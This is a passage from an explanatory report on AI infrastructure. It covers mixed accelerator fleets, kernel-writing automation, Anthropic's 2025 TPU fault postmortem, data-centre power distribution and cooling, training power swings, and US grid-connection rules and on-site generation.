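CadenceRL gives the cheaper chips large batches of short attempts and moves the long ones to the H800s. Compared with the best existing system, it generated up to 48% more tokens a second and reduced the time within which 95% of attempts finished by up to 64%. The highest output per dollar came from a cluster that used no H800s for generation. On H800s alone, CadenceRL was no faster than its competitors with an 8-billion-parameter model and slower with larger ones, so the extra output comes from the variety of chips. But the test gave the weight updates more hardware than they needed, and a system short of chips for updates would gain less.

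Generation also tolerates interruptions. If a generation chip fails or its owner takes it back, the system loses the attempts in progress on that chip, whereas losing a training chip can interrupt a whole training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes one system, RLBoost, that uses spare GPUs their owner can reclaim at any time, and another, ROSE, that borrows idle GPUs from an inference service.

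Differences in precision need more care here than in ordinary training. A weight update depends on the probability the model gave each token when it wrote an attempt. If the generating chips calculate in 8 bits and the training chips in 16, their probabilities differ slightly, so the update treats the attempts as if a slightly different model had written them. Systems that generate at lower precision usually correct for this by weighting each token according to the ratio of the two probabilities.

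### Why kernels multiply

Even if a company runs each job on only one kind of chip, its software still has to work on every kind it uses. Most developers write models in PyTorch, a programming framework that offers over 3,000 operations, such as multiplying matrices or sorting numbers. Each operation needs a kernel for the chip that runs it. Manufacturers supply kernels for the common operations. A kernel written for an Nvidia GPU will not run unchanged on Google's or Amazon's chips, and one tuned for an older Nvidia GPU may be slow on a newer one.

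Groq's and SambaNova's software each supported only a few hundred PyTorch operations when Golden and colleagues tested them. Compiling a model, which means translating it into instructions for the chip, took up to 5,000 times as long on specialised accelerators as on GPUs. On Groq it could take over 75 minutes, and the time grew in proportion to the number of chips. Such delays are impractical for a researcher who changes the model several times a day, though an inference service that seldom changes its model can accept them.

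The team also spent about a year and a half getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks, although Groq advertised support for Llama. The only versions that worked were ones Groq's engineers had compiled by hand. A large customer would probably get more help than a group of researchers, but someone would still have to do the work.

Meta plans four generations of its MTIA chips in two years, and has to support them as well as its GPUs. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper about a Meta system that writes kernels automatically, explains that the number of kernels grows with the number of chip types and generations, times the number of model designs, times the number of operations in each. Meta's advertising models use over 200 operations just to prepare their input data. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one platform. At that rate, 200 operations on three platforms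 would take one person 25 to 100 years. Simple kernels take much less time, but new chips arrive every 12 to 18 months and make some of the old tuning obsolete.

A single missing kernel can keep a model off a chip or force the company to run part of the model elsewhere. In one case at Meta, preparing the input on separate servers raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds, close to the 100-millisecond limit for choosing an advertisement. Advertising models use more unusual operations than language models do, so a company that serves only language models would have fewer kernels to write.

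### Faults that appear on one platform

Software can also run on every platform but give worse answers on one of them. Anthropic aims for the same quality from Claude on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, gives enough detail to show that two of the faults involved particular hardware.

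| Fault | Cause | Specific to one platform? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Routing error | No |
| Wrong characters appeared in answers | Misconfigured TPU servers | Yes |
| The likeliest next token sometimes disappeared | Bug in the TPU compiler | Yes |

The routing error began on August 5 and sent some short requests to servers meant for very long prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, but 16% in the worst hour on August 31, after Anthropic changed its load balancing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The same error could have happened on a uniform fleet.

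The other two faults came from changes deployed on August 25 and 26. A configuration error on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word.

The compiler bug was harder to find. Claude calculated next-token probabilities in 16 bits, but the TPU compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. Parts of the program then got different results for which token was most likely, and the program sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.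 Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

Two of the three faults therefore depended on the hardware. The third did not, and it is the only one with a published share of affected requests. A company that used only TPUs could have had both of the TPU faults. Running several platforms made the problem harder to diagnose, because users reported different symptoms at different rates, which did not point to a single cause. Anthropic also has to check every infrastructure change on all three platforms. The variety helped in one way, because requests served by Trainium and Nvidia chips avoided the TPU faults.

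### Can AI write the kernels?

Meta's KernelEvolve is the best-documented attempt to reduce the work of supporting many kinds of chips. An engineer specifies an operation and a chip, and a language model writes candidate kernels. The system compiles each one, compares its results with those of a trusted version, measures its speed, and identifies what limits that speed. The model uses this information to write better candidates, often through hundreds of attempts. Because public models were not trained on code for Meta's own chips, the system also gives them the chips' manuals.

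KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for all 160 basic operations that Meta tested on each of three chips: Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI350 and MTIA. Work that had taken experts weeks now takes hours. Meta's blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that, in production, the generated kernels increased the inference output of one advertising model on Nvidia GPUs by over 60% and the training speed of another on MTIA by over 25%. The Nvidia result is especially strong evidence because the model already used optimised kernels, including Nvidia's own. The post also reports speed-ups of up to 17 times for individual kernels, but these are relative to standard PyTorch, which can be slow for unusual operations.

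A generated kernel may be fast only on data sizes close to those it was tuned for. One kernel for convolution, an operation that combines neighbouring items in a sequence, was 1.62 times as fast as the best standard version on the data sizes Meta uses. It ran at half the standard version's speed on a much larger size that the system had not tuned it for. A company can have the system write another kernel for each important size, but then it has more kernels to test and maintain.

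Meta got these results with thousands of existing kernels and large numbers of chips for testing new ones, so a smaller company may not get the same benefit immediately. But the paper names Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that write the code, and much stronger ones are now available. The cost of writing kernels has probably fallen further since, making a second kind of chip worthwhile for more buyers.

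It is less clear that checking kernels has become easier. KernelEvolve tests each kernel against a reference, which catches many mistakes. But Anthropic's compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after the faulty one, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Finding such a bug requires testing the complete model on each platform, under the conditions of real use.

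## Power inside the data centre: distribution, cooling and load swings

Software that runs on several kinds of chip is useful only if the building can power and cool them all. Many buildings now receiving AI hardware were built when racks drew far less power, and each new generation of chips draws more power in the same space.

### From the substation to the chip

Power reaches a large site at tens or hundreds of thousands of volts, but a chip runs at about one volt. Each conversion along the way turns some of the power into heat. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the route at a Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. The table uses typical engineering values for losses in transformers and backup supply, and Meta's figures for the later stages.

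| Stage | What it does | Loss or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Substation and transformers | Lower the voltage in steps to 415–480 volts | Typically lose 1–2% |
| Backup supply | Batteries carry the load until generators start | Typically loses 3–6% if all the power passes through it |
| Main switchboard | Divides power between computing and cooling | About 3 MW |
| Power panel | Feeds a group of racks | Up to 197.5 kW |
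| Rack power supplies | Turn alternating current (AC) into low-voltage direct current (DC) | Lose 4% |
| Voltage regulators | Lower the voltage again for each component | Lose 15%, not counting CPUs and GPUs |

Small losses at each stage add up. The research firm Enverus estimates that 79.8% of grid power reaches the processors in a conventional AI data centre, according to Nexithon Technologies' *79.8% to 93.8%* (2026). With mid-range losses in the transformers and backup supply, about 90% reaches the regulators, which would have to lose 11% of that to match Enverus's total. That is plausible, but Enverus modelled the total rather than measuring it at a site.

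### Where the rest of the power goes

Enverus's figure covers only electrical conversion, not the power that other equipment uses. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPUs account for about 40% of a site's power at peak, using three ratios for Nvidia's GB200 systems:

site power ÷ GPU power = 1.53 (rest of the server) × 1.14 (other computing equipment) × 1.4 (cooling and losses) = 2.44

| Use | Watts for every 1,000 W of GPUs | Share of site power |
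|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1,000 | 41% |
| Rest of the servers: CPUs, links between GPUs, storage | 530 | 22% |
| Other computing equipment, such as network switches | 214 | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 698 | 29% |

The first two ratios come from Nvidia's specifications. The third is the average of a survey figure for large data centres (1.44) and an estimate for AI sites (1.35). It varies most in practice because some chillers use twice as much power as others for the same cooling.

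Other estimates put the chips' share higher. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, puts GPUs at 50–60% of the energy used by the largest cloud companies' data centres. Brookings, an American research institute, says servers take about 75% of the electricity at large sites built for AI, compared with 63% in Epoch AI's breakdown. Much of the gap comes from the overhead for cooling and losses. If this overhead multiplies power use by 1.2 instead of 1.4, GPUs take 48% of the power and servers 73%. The chips' share is also higher when measured as energy over a whole year, because cooling equipment works hardest on only a few hot days.

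Meta's site falls between these estimates. Its 60 main switchboards can supply about 180 MW in total, and 83,000 GPUs at their planned limit of 960 watts each would draw 80 MW, or 44% of that capacity.

### Denser racks and liquid cooling

An ordinary data-centre rack draws roughly 10 kW. Meta allows 17.7 kW for a rack of 16 H100s and 49.6 kW for a rack of 36 GB200s. Nvidia's own GB200 design puts 72 GPUs in one rack, which raises the rack's power above 100 kW. Nvidia's power equipment for its new Vera Rubin racks can supply up to 330 kW, according to *800 VDC Architecture*, a company white paper by Huntington and Tu. Later designs aim for 570 kW and then about 1 MW.

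Racks are getting denser partly because each GPU draws more power, up to 1,200 watts for a GB200 compared with 700 for an H100. The other reason is that Nvidia's NVLink connections, which let many GPUs work almost as one, use copper cables with a short reach, so the GPUs have to be close together.

Air cannot easily cool a 120 kW rack. Removing 10 kW with air that warms by 15°C takes about 0.6 cubic metres of air a second. A 120 kW rack would need 6.7 cubic metres a second, which would have to blow through the front of the rack at about 5 metres a second. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat per litre, so 2 litres a second would be enough. In a liquid-cooled rack, pumps push coolant through metal plates attached directly to the chips.

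Older buildings often have no pipes to carry this heat away. Meta's site has none, so each rack of GB200s stands beside two racks of radiators and fans, which cool the liquid with the building's air. The extra equipment uses only about 3% as much power as the servers, but a group of 72 GPUs fills six rack positions instead of one or two. An air-cooled building can therefore take liquid-cooled chips if it has spare floor space.

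### Why the industry is moving to 800 volts

Denser racks also strain the wiring. Two formulas explain the problem:

power = voltage × current

heat lost in a conductor = current² × resistance

Most current AI racks distribute power at about 54 volts DC. A 1 MW rack would need 18,500 amps at that voltage, compared with 1,250 at 800 volts. The higher voltage would cut the loss in a copper bar with a resistance of 10 micro-ohms from 3.4 kW to 16 watts. In practice, designers use much of this gain to make the conductors thinner, because a bar that can carry 18,500 amps takes up space that could hold chips.

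The gain is smaller in the wiring between the electrical room and the racks, which already runs at 415 or 480 volts AC. NVIDIA says 800-volt DC delivers 85% more power than 415-volt AC through conductors of the same size and needs 45% less copper. Most of the increase in power follows from the voltages and the number of conductors. Each of the three conductors in a 415-volt AC supply carries 240 watts per amp, while each of the two in an 800-volt DC supply carries 400, which is 67% more.

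A site can also save energy by converting AC to DC once, where power enters the building, and skipping several later conversion stages. Enverus estimates from a model that 93.8% of grid power would reach the processors in such a design. If that is right, the chips would get nearly 18% more power from the same grid connection, which is a large gain for an operator that can't get a bigger connection.

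Few sites have this design yet. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia backed a common 800-volt standard in August 2026 (Patrizio, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and Nvidia back 800V DC standard for AI data centers*). More than 80 companies are building equipment for it (NVIDIA, *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*). In November the Chinese company Envision began running an 800-volt system commercially at its Galaxy campus, which Udinmwen (2026) describes as a world first in *China may have just solved AI's biggest bottleneck*.

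AC remains the default for Nvidia's systems, and Huntington and Tu expect the two to coexist. Their white paper gives three ways to introduce 800 volts:

| Where AC becomes 800-volt DC | Typical size | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| In a power rack beside the computing racks | 660 kW | Production from the third quarter of 2026 |
| At the end of a row of racks | Up to 2 MW | Third quarter of 2027 at the earliest |
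| In a unit that supplies a large part of a data hall | About 4.8 MW | Next-generation electronic transformers around 2029 |

The power rack works in an existing AC building and frees space in the computing racks. But it does not deliver the efficiency gain that Enverus modelled, because the building keeps its AC equipment and the computing rack still lowers 800 volts to 54.

High-voltage DC also needs new safety equipment. Alternating current falls to zero 100 or 120 times a second, which helps put out an electric arc, while an arc in a DC circuit can keep burning. Nvidia's connectors therefore cut the power before a technician can unplug a cable. The industry is still working on grounding, circuit breakers and certification for whole data halls.

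### Why training makes power rise and fall

The chips in a training run work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new rack power supply, reports that an H100's power falls by 80% almost instantly when it switches from computing to communicating. With tens of thousands of GPUs in one job, the site's demand can rise and fall by tens of megawatts.

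Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia recorded these swings on racks of H100s during a large training run (*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, 2025). The GPUs' power draw swung between near their thermal design power and near idle, with most of the variation at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second.

Swings at these speeds are much too fast for power stations to follow. NVIDIA says generators need between 1 and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Regular swings can also build up if they match a frequency at which part of the power system resonates. Long transmission lines tend to resonate below 1 cycle a second, neighbouring generators at about 1–2.5, and the shafts of large turbines from about 7 upwards. Choukse and colleagues warn of damage to shafts, but their own figures show the main swings overlapping with the ranges for transmission lines and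 neighbouring generators.

They compare three remedies:

| Remedy | How it works | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, called Firefly | Gives a GPU filler calculations when its activity drops | Slows training by less than 5% and wastes energy | Needs constant monitoring, and a fault in the filler can crash the training job |
| Power floor in the GPU | A GB200 keeps drawing a minimum amount of power and changes its draw gradually | 10.5% more energy with a floor at 90% of thermal design power | Still allows swings of about 20% |
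| Batteries or capacitors in the rack | Charge while chips communicate and discharge while they compute | Extra equipment, but little wasted energy | Slow ramps need a lot of storage |

The 10.5% comes from a simulation based on the recorded H100 run, and the battery results are also simulated. The GPU's power floor alone may not meet a strict utility's limits. If the utility lets a 100 MW job vary by only 10 MW, a 20% swing is twice the limit. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage in the racks with controls in the GPU or software.

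Suppose a 120 kW rack's power draw drops by 80%, or 96 kW, during a half-second pause. The rack must store 48 kilojoules to keep its draw from the grid constant. If the job stops and the utility wants the draw to fall gradually over a minute, the rack has to absorb 2,880 kilojoules, 60 times as much. Each 18.3 kW supply in Nvidia's new power rack stores 1,200 joules, enough for 0.07 seconds at full power. It can smooth the abrupt changes at the start and end of a swing but cannot cover a half-second pause.

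The choice of remedy also affects how many chips a site can hold. Filler work and power floors raise the average draw but do not change the peak. Storage can lower the peak, which frees capacity for more chips.

Meta uses a simpler version of the software remedy. Its monitoring was too slow to start filler work at the right moment, so a small filler program runs constantly and backs off when the training job needs the same part of the GPU. The program can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the power pulses from training on a cluster that filled the site.

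Utilities can detect these swings from outside the data centre. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of field evidence, describes an oscillation of about 0.4 cycles a second that at first looked like a fault in the grid. It appeared in a year of measurements by Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia. Dominion also recorded an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second that lasted two hours. The data centre's owner traced that one to its backup power equipment, so smoothing the chips' power use might not have prevented it.

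### When data centres disconnect all at once

Backup equipment can cause a larger problem for the grid when it works as intended. When a power line fails, the voltage nearby dips for a fraction of a second until the grid's protection isolates the fault. Many data centres respond by switching to their own batteries and generators, which leaves the grid with more generation than demand, so its frequency and voltage rise.

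The largest such event in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a line failed in Northern Virginia. According to PJM, data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected first. This raised the voltage, and another 1,099 MW disconnected. Total demand on PJM's system fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, well within the 30-minute standard, and the event did no serious harm to the grid. Because the grid had cleared the fault normally, PJM concluded that the data centres were too sensitive.

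Two earlier events in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, each involved about 1,500 MW of load. In the 2024 event, the voltage dipped six times, for no more than 66 milliseconds each. About 1,260 MW dropped off at the third dip and stayed off for hours, according to POWER Magazine. Backup systems that count dips and switch over after several in quick succession would behave this way. The utility's equipment disconnected none of the load. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counts about 60 data-centre connections that lost between 2 and 85 MW each, so the risk does not come only from gigawatt campuses.

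Regulators now want data centres to stay connected during brief faults, or "ride through" them. In May 2026 NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued its highest level of alert on large computing loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says sudden disconnections and oscillations happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to react. In July the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to submit binding standards by the end of the year.

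The draft rules cover computing loads of 50 MW or more on high-voltage connections (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the regulator in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), but PJM doesn't expect NERC's minimum requirements for riding through faults until 2027. Texas's regulator moved faster, approving ride-through rules in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*).

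### Different racks in one building

A data centre can have enough power in total but too little where a new rack needs it. One of Meta's 197.5 kW panels could feed eleven H100 racks, which would use 99% of its rating. A GB200 rack with its GPUs at 1,200 watts needs 56.2 kW, so only three fit, leaving 29 kW that only a smaller load could use. Meta limits this waste by installing panels whose combined capacity exceeds what the switchboard above them can supply, so the switchboard can still be fully used when a panel is not.

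The switchboards are harder to balance because each one feeds a different mix of GPU, network, storage and cooling racks. At Meta's site, more than half of the switchboards had at least 160 kW to spare, while 13% had less than 50 kW. The uneven mix left 5–10% of the power unused. A training job that spans the whole site cannot easily use the spare power, because the GPUs on the fullest switchboard limit how fast the rest can run. Meta could move some storage and service racks to even out the load, but moving GPU racks would have meant re-laying their fibre-optic cables.

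Meta recovers some of the unused power with a program called Dimmer, which lets GPUs run faster where power is available. When a switchboard or panel reaches 97% of its limit, averaged over seven seconds, Dimmer lowers the power limits of the GPUs it feeds. It starts with GPUs running low-priority jobs and spreads the reduction over many GPUs. Dimmer can act in time because circuit breakers tolerate short overloads. A panel can run 10% over its rating for 17 minutes, but at 40% over it trips after 60 seconds. Dimmer adds about 2% to the site's output.

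Mixed racks also differ in their load patterns. Inference requests arrive independently, so a building that combines inference with training has smaller power swings relative to its total demand than one full of training racks. Cerebras systems would add little to the swings because their idle power is high. The power floor that Choukse and colleagues tested is a feature of the GB200, so an operator with older GPUs in the same building needs software or energy storage to smooth the swings from those GPUs.

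### How many chips fit in a power budget

Meta has to plan the power for new accelerators 6–12 months before they are generally available. Reserving each chip's full thermal design power would be the safest choice, but it would leave room for fewer chips. Ardestani and colleagues instead look for the power limit that gives the highest total output:

total output = output per GPU × (power budget ÷ power per GPU, including its share of other equipment)

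Their simulations of large training runs gave these results for the GB200:

| Power limit per GPU | Output per GPU | Output of the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 106% |

Meta chose 960 watts per GPU, which made room for about 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000 and raised the expected output by 11%. However, network limits kept the final number of GPUs to about 83,000. Once the chips were running, measurements showed that the racks could support 1,020 watts per GPU, which added another 2–3% to output.

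Decode offers a larger saving because H100s usually draw only 45–60% of their thermal design power during it. If an operator reserves 100 MW for H100s, excluding servers, networks and cooling, it can power about 143,000 chips at the full 700 watts each. Capping them at 60%, or 420 watts, raises that to about 238,000 chips, an increase of 67%.

The gain from capping chips is smaller when the power budget also covers the rest of the computing equipment. By Epoch AI's ratio for H100 servers, that equipment draws about 574 watts per chip, and capping the chip does not reduce this. A 100 MW budget for all computing equipment would power about 78,000 uncapped chips or 101,000 capped ones, a gain of 28%.

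A cap that is too low can also slow decode. When Meta lowered the GB200's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts, memory bandwidth stayed the same, but at 800 watts (67% of the maximum) it fell by 15%. Other chips will have different thresholds, so an operator has to measure each type before choosing a cap.

Capped chips are also less flexible. Prefill can use nearly all of an H100's 700 watts, so a chip limited to 420 watts would read prompts more slowly. The operator cannot lift the cap on every chip, because 238,000 chips at full power would need 167 MW. Moving 30,000 of them to prefill at 700 watts would take another 8.4 MW. Freeing that much power would mean switching off 20,000 other chips or leaving 30,000 others idle, since an idle H100 still draws about 140 watts.

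A site that relies on power caps also needs them to keep working when its control software fails. At Meta, each server returns to a safe power limit if it stops receiving regular signals from the controller.

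## Getting gigawatts to a site: grid connections, on-site plants and flexible demand

Power caps let a site run more chips on its electricity supply, but the site has to get that supply first. Developers plan to finish a data centre in one to two years, but Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50–60% of projects to take longer (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). Grid connections are a common cause of these delays.

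### Why the connection takes longer than the building

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes a process that is roughly the same on every major US grid:

1. The grid operator simulates peak demand with the new power plant or data centre added. If a line or transformer would overload, it estimates the cost of an upgrade.
2. The developer sees the estimate and decides whether to go on.
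3. The operator works out the physical connection and quotes for that too.
4. The developer signs an agreement, and only then does the utility start building.

The median US power plant waited less than 20 months for its connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. For agreements signed in 2023, the paperwork alone took a median of 34 months. Data centres wait in a separate queue, but delays to power plants still affect them because a region short of generation has little power to supply to new customers.

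Studies of large loads are faster, taking some grid operators about nine months, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, though the number of new requests is causing further delays. If the study finds an overload, construction adds years. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, which commonly takes two years or more. A new transmission line also needs a route, permits and landowners' consent. In a survey cited by Works in Progress, power developers named transmission construction as the top cause of delay.

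Withdrawn requests also slow the queue. Applying is cheap and the order is first come, first served, so developers apply early, sometimes for the same project in several places. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests submitted since 2000. Each study assumes that earlier projects will pay for their upgrades, so a withdrawal can force the operator to redo the studies of later projects. When one 242 MW wind farm was already running, a restudy raised its upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million, or from about $140 to $410 per kilowatt.

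Grid operators have responded with higher deposits, requirements for proof that developers have land, and "cluster" studies that assess many projects together. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a fast-track study, since developers know better than officials how likely their projects are to succeed. An auction would probably clear out weak projects, but it would not shorten the construction that follows.

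Because so many requests are speculative, the size of a queue is a poor forecast of demand. ERCOT (2026), which runs the main Texas grid, was tracking about 474 GW of requests from large users in June 2026, around 90% of them from data centres. The total was 5.5 times the grid's record demand. In October 2025, data-centre requests totalled only 143.5 GW.

In PJM's territory, by contrast, estimates fell. PJM had planned a backstop purchase of 6,800 MW for data centres, but it may need as little as 630 MW after local utilities lowered their forecasts, according to Jefferies analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). PJM has no queue for large loads and relies on the forecasts utilities submit, so a change in the utilities' judgement directly affects its plans.

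### Federal rules

On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. FERC called it one of its most significant actions to modernise the country's electricity markets. The orders cover single sites of 50 MW or more on lines above 69 kilovolts. Their main points are:

- A study should take no more than 60 to 90 days.
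- Applicants must disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere.
- Operators must offer interim service while upgrades are under way, and new kinds of service for customers that can limit their demand when the grid is strained.
- Customers must commit to a minimum payment towards the grid's costs, backed by credit, so that others do not pay for lines to a data centre that never opens.
- Power plants next to a large load, or within two substations of it, get their own faster study.

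The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, already works at about this speed. It offers 90-day studies to large loads that come with their own designated generating capacity.

PJM expects 30 GW of new demand by 2030 and as much as 70% of the data centres still to be built in the country. On October 9 FERC rejected most of its plan for large loads, including interim service and a rule that encouraged customers to bring new generating capacity. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC did so because curtailing customers without matching generation would intrude on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory.

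PJM and the other grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM proposed studying large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That is four times FERC's upper limit for a load study, although PJM's review would also settle where the extra power comes from. A week later, FERC approved a faster study process for MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, whose queue cycles hold about 125 GW of generation and storage (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). These changes are all too recent to have shortened a data centre's wait.

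### The Texas batch process

Texas runs its own grid, which FERC's six orders don't cover. Its grid operator used to study large loads one at a time, and each new project could invalidate the studies of those ahead of it. In June 2026 it became the first US grid operator to study them in batches, under rules that apply to sites of more than 75 MW. In the first batch, called Batch Zero, a project that has finished its earlier studies may keep the capacity set in those studies. Other projects get all, part or none of what they asked for, depending on what the transmission grid can carry.

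ERCOT published a timetable in June, which has since changed in places:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 10, 2026 | Developers submit their technical studies |
| August 31, 2026 (originally August 7) | ERCOT classifies projects provisionally |
| April 9, 2027 | ERCOT reports how much power each project can have |
| Second quarter of 2027 | Developers post financial security and prove they control the site |
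| Summer 2027 | Applications open for the next batch |
| Autumn 2027 | ERCOT publishes the final transmission plan |

A developer that met the first deadline therefore waits nine months for an allocation and more than a year for the list of upgrades, which must then be built.

The August date slipped because Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT to verify every data-centre project before moving it forward. ERCOT announced the delay the same day in *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026). Any project that does not comply "must be denied" a connection. Utility Dive calls the order a moratorium, but Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* notes that it does not ban data-centre development. ERCOT aims to file its audit report on December 10. As of August, ERCOT had not asked to move the April deadline, because it did not yet know how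 the audit would affect the study.

Texas has been more accommodating on money. In September its utility commission dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and gave developers longer to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). These changes make it cheaper to build in the state, but also to hold a place in line for a grid connection for a project that may never be built.

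Developers can connect sooner by building generation on site, which ERCOT subtracts from the transmission capacity the project needs. They can also let ERCOT cut the site's demand automatically when nearby lines are congested. In return, the site can use part of the grid before the upgrades are complete.

### Generating power on site

xAI's first Memphis data centre could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it came online in 2024. The company installed 422 MW of gas turbines instead of waiting, and planned to keep them as emergency backup once the transmission upgrades were complete. It later placed more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, for its second site.

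According to Works in Progress, 62% of data centres are considering off-grid power, for speed or reliability. The insurance broker Howden calculates that data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power, or roughly 110 GW, from off-grid sources to stay at about 5% of US grid capacity until 2030. Howden thinks they are unlikely to get that much.

**Gas turbines.** The large turbines that utilities buy are the obvious choice for a gigawatt site, but by August 2025 the main manufacturers had backlogs reaching to 2029 or later, according to *Bridging the Gap* (Long and Lee, 2025). A company ordering one then would have waited about as long as the median power plant waits for a grid connection. *Bridging the Gap* assumes that new power infrastructure costs $1,500 per kilowatt to build.

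A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators. A 500 MW site with 50 MW turbines would need only ten if none ever failed or needed maintenance. Adding two spares raises the cost, at Long and Lee's price, from $1,500 to $1,800 per kilowatt of demand, excluding fuel.

Aeroderivative turbines, which are based on jet engines, produce tens of megawatts each and start within minutes. They arrive largely assembled, so a company that can find them may have power in months. But they burn more gas per kilowatt-hour than a large plant that recovers its waste heat, and supplying a gigawatt takes dozens of them.

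**Fuel cells** make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction rather than by burning it. They come in small factory-built units that an operator can add as the site grows, and they emit far less of the nitrogen oxides that complicate air permits for turbines. However, they usually cost more per kilowatt than turbines, and they also need a gas pipeline.

**Solar with batteries.** Solar panels have no fuel cost, but a data centre also needs power at night. In a sunny region, where panels average a quarter of their rated output, each kilowatt of constant demand takes 4 kilowatts of panels. If the panels meet that demand directly for eight hours a day, batteries have to supply the other 16 kilowatt-hours. At assumed prices of $1,000 per kilowatt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the total is $7,200 per kilowatt of constant demand. Several cloudy days in a row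 would still leave the site short of power, so in practice it would keep gas generators or a grid connection as well. Land is also a limit, since the 4 GW of panels for a 1 GW site would cover roughly 80 square kilometres.

**Nuclear plants.** Existing reactors suit data centres because they run day and night. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner had closed in 2019 and planned to restart. Few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. Buying the output of a reactor that is already running is easier, but it takes power from other customers without adding any. New reactors add power, but they are slow and expensive to build. The two newest in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, about a decade after construction began. They cost more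 than $30 billion for 2.2 GW, or roughly $14,000 per kilowatt.

Most sites that start on their own power will eventually want a grid connection because grid power, according to Works in Progress, is more reliable and, on average, cheaper. FERC's orders also reduce the savings from connecting to the grid but relying on an on-site plant. A data centre beside its own power plant would have to pay for some grid services based on its full demand, even if it draws no power from the grid, because it still benefits from the grid's stability.

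### Connecting sooner by stepping back at peaks

Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand is highest, such as on very hot afternoons. For the rest of the year, much of the equipment sits partly idle. Long and Lee estimate average use at about 53% of capacity. A data centre that can cut its demand in those peak hours may fit on the existing grid without new plants or lines.

Duke University's *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) estimated how much new demand the US grid could take on these terms. Long and Lee report two of its cases:

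| Share of the year's energy given up | Equivalent at full power | New demand the grid could take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 hours | 76 GW |
| 1% | 88 hours | 126 GW |

The average cut would last 1.7 to 2.5 hours, and in 88% of the affected hours the data centres could keep at least half their load. For comparison, the lowest standard tier of data centre allows 29 hours of downtime a year.

Raising the new demand by 66%, from 76 to 126 GW, quadruples the energy each site must forgo, because the added load fills the gaps between the old peaks. A national total also does not show whether the line serving a particular site has room. The Texas scheme addresses this problem by letting ERCOT cut demand when local lines are full.

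Losing 1% of a site's computing time can cost less than installing generators for the whole site. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Abilene campus cost about $31.2 billion, or $6.2 billion a year over five years. Losing 1% of its output would therefore waste about $62 million of capital a year, and losing 0.25% about $16 million. Generators for the whole site, about 1.15 GW at $1,500 per kilowatt, would cost $1.7 billion, or $86 million a year over 20 years before interest, fuel and maintenance. Batteries able to carry half the load for two and a half hours would cost around $290 million at the price assumed above and would let the chips keep working through an average event. Leaving the finished site unconnected for a year would waste the full $6.2 billion.

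This strongly favours flexibility, provided that it gets the site connected sooner. The calculation includes only capital, and a company with customers waiting could lose more than that in revenue.

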